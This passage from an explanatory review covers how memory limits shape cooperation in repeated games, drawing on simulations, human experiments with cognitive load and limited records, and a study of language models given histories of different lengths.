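| Self-interest | 9, 7, 10, 2 | Both defect | 99.9% | 99.1% |

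Players did worse in all four games when they also had a second game to play, although the drops in the prisoner's dilemma and weak alternation were small enough to be due to chance. Divided attention could explain these results even if players carried no habits from one game to the other. Bednar and colleagues therefore also compared how people played the same game alongside different second games.

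In weak alternation, players cooperated with each other in 31% of rounds if their other game was the prisoner's dilemma and 11% if it was strong alternation. They took turns 18% of the time when the other game was the prisoner's dilemma and 37% when it was strong alternation. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defected in 46% of rounds if they were also playing the self-interest game, compared with 23% if they were also playing strong alternation. Divided attention is a poor explanation for that difference, because the self-interest game is very easy, and students who played it alone took 0.62 seconds per round.

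These differences all go in the direction Bednar and colleagues predicted, but the evidence is not strong. Each comparison involves six groups of four players on each side, and only the difference in mutual cooperation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Bednar and colleagues also propose predicting which game will influence the other from the entropy of the outcomes when people play each game alone. They expect games with low entropy to have more influence. The self-interest game has 0.02 bits, the prisoner's dilemma and strong alternation 1.68 each, and weak alternation 1.98, out of a maximum of 2. One weakness is that the measure depends only on how often each outcome occurs, not on the order. Two players who take turns perfectly have an entropy of 1 bit, although anyone watching could predict their next moves.

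When people play two games at the same time, it is hard to tell which one is influencing how they play the other. To find out, Liu, Bednar and colleagues (2018), in *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games*, had people play one game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switch to a new game with one partner while continuing the old game with the other. When one game was a prisoner's dilemma and the other rewarded taking turns, people used strategies from the old game in the new one.

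Liu and colleagues also found that people who played the self-interest game, whether it was their old game or their new one, reached efficient outcomes in their other game more often than the control group did. In the earlier experiment, the self-interest game seemed to do harm. Players of the prisoner's dilemma got 73% of the possible gains above the minimum when they played it alone, 64% alongside strong alternation, and 52% alongside the self-interest game. An easy second game may leave people more attention for the harder one, but it may get them used to defecting. The two experiments give conflicting evidence about which effect is stronger.

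Habits do not always carry over from one game to another. Duffy and Fehr (2014) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to cooperation. Learning to cooperate in the stag hunt did not lead people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and a history of defection in the prisoner's dilemma did not lead them to defect in the stag hunt. Duffy and Fehr conclude that payoffs matter much more than precedent. Their players met anonymous partners at random, whereas those in the other two experiments had fixed partners, which may have made habits easier to establish.

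### When more strategies are a disadvantage

In simulations by Schmid and colleagues, learners limited to reactive strategies often beat memory-one learners because they had fewer strategies to search through. Every reactive strategy is also a memory-one strategy, so the memory-one learners had all the same strategies available.

Schmid and colleagues then asked which strategy sets would last if players with more successful sets became more common. The next table gives the row player's average payoff in a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.6, when payoffs had a moderate influence on learning. Unconditional learners cooperate with a fixed probability, whatever the other player does.

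| | Other player is memory-one | Other player is reactive | Other player is unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-one | 0.154 | 0.106 | 0.047 |
| Reactive | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.099 |
| Unconditional | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.066 |

If all three kinds of learner are present at the start, everyone ends up reactive and earns 0.140. If everyone used the memory-one set, each would earn 0.154, but a reactive learner who joined them would earn 0.184, so the richer set cannot last. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma.

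Even when cooperating reduces a player's payoff little enough for memory-one learners to last, the outcome may depend on which type of learner the population starts with. With c = 0.4 and the strongest influence that Schmid and colleagues tried, a population of either memory-one or reactive learners can keep out the other type.

The problem also arises with other strategy sets and in other games. Memory-one learners had a similar advantage over memory-two learners. Memory dilemmas were also common in snowdrift games, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector. In harmony games, where cooperating is always best, the reverse sometimes happened: populations earned the most with a simpler set, but learners with a richer set could invade.

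Schmid and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on how learners came up with new strategies. They made probabilities near 0 and 1 more common, so that all learners would try extreme strategies more often, whichever set they had. This changed little, and learners with simpler sets usually kept their advantage.

### Choosing a strategy from a few remembered payoffs

A player who can keep only one strategy has to decide when to replace it, which requires some record of how well it has done. Evolutionary models often assume that players recall only one round when they choose an action, but know everyone's exact average payoff when they choose whose strategy to copy. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) drops the assumption that players know these averages. In its most extreme case, players compare only the payoffs from the last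 round each of them played.

Suppose one player in a large population always defects and everyone else plays generous tit for tat, forgiving a defection with probability q. They play a donation game in which another round follows with probability δ, and players always copy whoever has the higher remembered payoff. The cooperators almost always meet each other, so they remember b − c. The defector remembers b if the other player cooperated in the last round and 0 if not.

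The other player cooperates in the last round if it is also the first, which has probability 1 − δ, or if they forgive the defector, which has probability δq. The defector therefore looks more successful than the cooperators with probability 1 − δ + δq. Cooperation is stable if this is less than one half, which means that

q < 1 − 1/(2δ).

When players compare true averages, the condition is instead q < 1 − c/(δb). In a long game with b = 10 and c = 1, cooperators can then forgive up to 90% of defections, but only 50% if players remember a single payoff. A higher benefit from cooperation does not raise the 50% limit, because a defector who has just been forgiven earns b and looks better than a cooperator, who earns b − c, however small c is.

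In simulations with c = 1, players with perfect payoff memory cooperated about half the time when b was 3 and 98% of the time when b was 10. Players who remembered only their last payoff cooperated 37% of the time when b was 3 and about half the time when b was 10. They also evolved to be less forgiving.

Remembering a second payoff makes a large difference. If b is 10 and c is 1, a cooperator's last two payoffs average 9. A defector's last two payoffs average 10 if the other player forgave both defections and 5 if they forgave only one. The defector therefore looks better with probability q² instead of q. The table extends this calculation to other memory lengths in a long game.

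| Payoffs remembered | Highest safe rate of forgiveness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 79% |
| All | 90% |

Glynatsi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations. Once players remembered two or three recent payoffs, cooperation came close to its level under perfect payoff memory.

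## Experiments that change how much players remember

In a simulation, the programmer decides how much each player remembers. Researchers who study people first have to work out which strategies the participants use, then find a way to change how much the participants can remember.

### The strategies people use

In 2018, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that always defect, tit for tat and grim trigger accounted for most of what people did. None of these strategies needs more than two states or one round of recall. In a later experiment, they asked participants to design strategies that would play in their place. Tit for tat and grim trigger were again common, but win-stay lose-shift was not, despite its success in simulations.

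People seem to look further back when their choices are not always carried out. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had people play games in which chance sometimes reversed their choices, usually one time in eight. When cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. One strategy that tolerates a first defection, tit for two tats, requires players to remember two rounds.

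Researchers usually infer strategies from choices. They list candidate strategies and assume that each person uses one of them, with occasional mistakes. They then estimate the share of people using each strategy and the rate of mistakes that together make everyone's choices most likely. The next table applies the first step to six rounds between Ann and Bob, assuming that Ann makes a mistake 10% of the time.

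| | Moves in rounds 1 to 6 | Probability of Ann's actual moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's moves | C D C C C C | |
| Ann's moves | C C D C C C | |
| Tit for tat predicts | C C D C C C | 53% |
| Tit for two tats predicts | C C C C C C | 5.9% |
| Grim trigger predicts | C C D D D D | 0.07% |

Ann's moves are nine times as likely under tit for tat as under tit for two tats, but only because of what she did in round 3. All three strategies would have predicted the same moves if Bob had cooperated throughout, and tit for tat and grim trigger would still have been indistinguishable if he had always defected. Different memory lengths are hard to tell apart because they lead to different choices only after certain histories, which may be rare, though noise makes them more common. The method also cannot find a strategy that is missing from the list.

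In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) have people play against robots that they know use grim trigger, which removes uncertainty about the opponent's strategy. This lets the researchers sort the play in each game into six categories and identify strategic mistakes. The design does not show how much people remember, because someone who always cooperates with the robot could be using any strategy that never defects first.

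### Giving players something else to remember

In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) had students play the game either without interruption or with a memory task after each round, finding matching pairs among 32 cards. Most of the uninterrupted students used strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift, and the rest used ones resembling generous tit for tat. The card task made strategies resembling generous tit for tat more common. Students who kept using ones resembling win-stay lose-shift did better in the game but worse at the card task, which suggests that the game and the card task competed for the same memory.

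*Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a change from a memory-two strategy to a memory-one strategy. But in their basic forms, win-stay lose-shift and generous tit for tat both use only the previous round. Win-stay lose-shift players also have to know their own move in that round, so the students may have stopped using their own moves rather than stopped using information from an earlier round.

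The card task may also have done more than fill up the students' memory. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (Soutschek and Schubert, 2015) compared tasks in which people had to keep updating what they remembered with tasks in which they only had to hold on to it. Only the updating tasks made people worse at using strategies. In terms of automata, this suggests that people find changing state harder than having many states.

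Duffy and Smith (2013), in *Cognitive load in the multi-player prisoner's dilemma game*, used a task of the second kind and did find an effect. Forty-eight students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. If x members of a group cooperated, each cooperator got 20x points and each defector got 20x + 40, so a player always earned 20 points more by defecting. Before each choice, students had 15 seconds to memorise a number, which had two digits in five groups and seven digits in the other seven groups. They earned nothing from a round if they could not recall the number afterwards. The table shows how often they cooperated.

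| Rounds | Two digits | Seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 54% | 52% |
| 6–10 | 41% | 39% |
| 11–15 | 51% | 36% |
| 16–20 | 44% | 34% |
| 21–25 | 36% | 33% |
| 26–30 | 21% | 36% |

Overall cooperation was similar, at 41% and 38%. The main difference came at the end, when students with the easier number defected more. Duffy and Smith compare their experiment to Neyman's theory, in which players cooperate because they cannot count to the last round. But students with seven digits to remember may have known the end was near and had too little attention left to plan for it.

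Duffy and Smith also found that students with two digits to remember were more likely to cooperate if more of the others had cooperated in the previous round. They found no such relationship among students with seven digits. However, the difference between the two estimates (0.29, with a standard error of about 0.17) is not significant at the 5% level, so this is only weak evidence that having more digits to remember changed how students responded to the others.

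Money could also explain the difference at the end. Students recalled 99% of the two-digit numbers but only 80% of the seven-digit ones, so those with the harder task could expect to be paid for fewer rounds. But Duffy and Smith found no relationship between cooperating in a round and recalling its number correctly, and the difference remained when they took recall into account. The small number of groups, only twelve, is a bigger concern. An earlier draft, Duffy and Smith (2012), also included three groups with a mixture of both tasks, and its main result was that students with the easier number moved towards defection faster over the whole game.

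Other studies disagree about whether mental load affects cooperation. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016) report no effect in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) had people classify sounds while they played and found that they cooperated and punished less.

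### Keeping track of several partners

Even a memory-one strategy requires a player to remember the last round correctly, which is harder with several partners. Stevens and colleagues tested this with 216 people, who saw the faces and names of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners and tried to recall whether each had cooperated last time. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer.

People made mistakes 9.5% of the time with 5 partners, 22.5% with 10 and 24% with 15. A guess is right half the time, so the last two figures are what we would expect if people guessed almost half of their answers. They made mistakes less than 10% of the time when they saw the same partner twice in a row, but about twice as often if even one other partner came in between. The number of earlier meetings with a partner made no difference.

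Stevens and colleagues then simulated populations in which players sometimes misremembered what a partner had done. The players used nine strategies, including tit for tat, generous tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. Cooperation did not survive at the error rates they had measured.

This may exaggerate the problem because the simulated partners cooperated or defected at random, so people had to remember each action separately. The actions of a real partner who usually cooperates are easier to remember, and someone who forgets the last one can still make a good guess.

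### Showing players a limited record

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled what players could know about their partners instead of distracting the players. They put 368 students into 46 groups of eight and randomly re-paired the members of each group every round. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Students did not know whom they were playing, but the screen showed what both players had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings with each other. They knew the game would stop at random after 150 to 200 rounds.

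Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 10% when students saw no record of past meetings, but eventually rose above 50% when they saw any record. Over the last 70 rounds that Ma and colleagues analysed, cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two past meetings.

The evidence that two meetings is best is weak, because cooperation with two meetings was significantly higher than with none or four, but not significantly higher than with one or three.

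Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer record of unbroken cooperation makes players less likely to defect, while a longer record that includes defections makes it harder to restore trust. They fitted a model in which a player who conditions on the partner's record cooperates with probability

(k/n)^(αn) × (1 − σⁿ),

where n is the number of meetings shown, k is the number in which the partner cooperated, α is about 0.097 and σ is about 0.30. If the partner always cooperated, this probability is 91% with two meetings and 99% with four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it falls from 80% to 76%. The model matches the results well, but Ma and colleagues chose α and σ to fit the cooperation rates, so this is not an independent test of their explanation.

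Players in this model use a counting strategy. Ma and colleagues classified 70–80% of the students as conditional cooperators, meaning that they mostly cooperated with partners who had cooperated at least half the time and defected against the rest.

### Language models with up to 80 rounds of history

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with large language models. They tested seven openly available models in four games, with two or three copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. Before each choice, the model received the rules and a record of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers told it to maximise its long-run payoff and to reason briefly before choosing, and said there was a 99% chance of another round. They ran each combination three times.

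The games were:

- A prisoner's dilemma with T = 300, R = 200 and P = 100.
- A public goods game, in which three players could each contribute a point to a pot that grew by half before they shared it equally.
- A traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claimed 2 to 5 points. Both received the lower claim, but if the claims differed, the lower claimant gained 2 points and the higher claimant lost 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
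- A trust game, in which both players got 10 points if they cooperated and 4 if they defected.

Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In these combinations, cooperation fell by 3 to 85 percentage points when the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. It fell for six of the seven models in the trust game, five in the public goods game and five in the traveller's dilemma, but only two in the prisoner's dilemma. The next table shows how often the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

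| Rounds shown | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 81.7% | 3–54% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 96.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 93.6% | 99.9–100% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 94.3% | 100% |
| 80 | 20.6% | 85.3% | 100% |

As in the human experiment, a single past round was enough to greatly increase cooperation. Liu and colleagues call the decline with longer histories a "memory curse" and compare it to the results of Ma and colleagues. But people's cooperation rate stayed above 50% when they were shown four past meetings, while GPT-OSS-20B's had already dropped to 36% with five rounds.

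Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to how long defections stay visible. The models choose partly at random, so one may defect by chance and the other may retaliate. Both defections soon drop out of a two-round history, but they stay in an 80-round history for a long time and can lead to more defections. Longer recall need not have this effect, since a counting partner who recalls 80 rounds would hardly react to a single defection.

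To test whether the length of the record or its content was responsible, Liu and colleagues still showed the models 80 rounds of the trust game but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table compares the results with those from the ordinary game.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
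| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

All five models cooperated more with the invented history than with either the real one or two real rounds alone. A long record therefore does not reduce cooperation if the record is good. Liu and colleagues did not run this test on GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When half of the 80 rounds were real, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated only 11% and 12% of the time.

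We would also expect this from any player who cooperates with cooperative partners, since the invented rounds falsely suggest that the other player is cooperative. Length is therefore not the whole explanation, but it could still matter when the record is mixed. In a traveller's dilemma version of the test, Liu and colleagues used invented histories containing both cooperation and defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after a purely cooperative history but only 3% after a mixed one. Two other models cooperated almost every time in both cases.

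Liu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, though their results are not consistent across models and games. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% when it had to answer without reasoning. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% with 2 rounds of history to 25% with 80, even without reasoning. In the public goods game with 80 rounds, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time when it reasoned and never when it answered directly.

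In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. This raised its cooperation rate in the trust game with 80 rounds of history from 35% to 100%, although the training included no examples from that game. Liu and colleagues selected the examples based on the reasoning, not the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have simply learned to cooperate more.

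When Liu and colleagues gave the two players in the trust game different amounts of history, the player with more history cooperated less. Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 32% of the time with 2 rounds of history and 4% with 80. In the public goods game, however, groups of three players using the same model cooperated more when one player saw 2 rounds and two saw 80 (90%) than when all three saw 2 (83%).

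These results show how seven particular models use a longer record. They don't show what longer recall makes possible, because a player who sees 80 rounds can always ignore the first 78 and play as if they had seen only two. More capable models might use the same record better.

### How these limits compare with the formal ones

The experiments change different things, and none of them exactly matches a limit from the theory.

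| Experiment | What changed | Closest idea in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Milinski and Wedekind | A card task between rounds | A cost for changing state |
| Duffy and Smith | Digits to remember while choosing | Fewer bits of working memory |
| Stevens and colleagues | Number of partners to keep track of | Mistakes about past actions |
| Ma and colleagues | Past meetings shown on screen | Recall length, counted separately for each partner |
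| Liu and colleagues | Past rounds shown to the model | Recall length |

The experiments by Ma et al. and Liu et al. come closest to the formal definition of recall length because they control exactly which past actions a player can see. But the students could still remember how their group tended to behave overall and adjust how they treated everyone. The language models also received the current round number, so even with no history, a model could cooperate in every third round, which a strategy with a recall length of 0 cannot do.

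Although Duffy and Smith's task resembles a limit on bits, the results make more sense if people have limited attention to divide between the game and the memory task. Storing a two-digit number takes about 7 bits and a seven-digit number about 23, while storing how many other group members cooperated in the last round takes only 2. If people stored information as computers do, the harder memory task would matter only to someone whose memory was already almost full.

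Misremembering also differs from ordinary mistakes in play. If Ann defects by accident, both players see it. If she defects because she wrongly remembers that Bob defected, she thinks she is punishing him, while he sees an unprovoked defection. A strategy that corrects accidental defections may not work when the players disagree about what happened.

None of these experiments limits the number of states or charges for them, so they do not test whether people drop punishments they never use. Researchers could test this by having people design automata to play for them and deducting a small amount from their earnings for each state.
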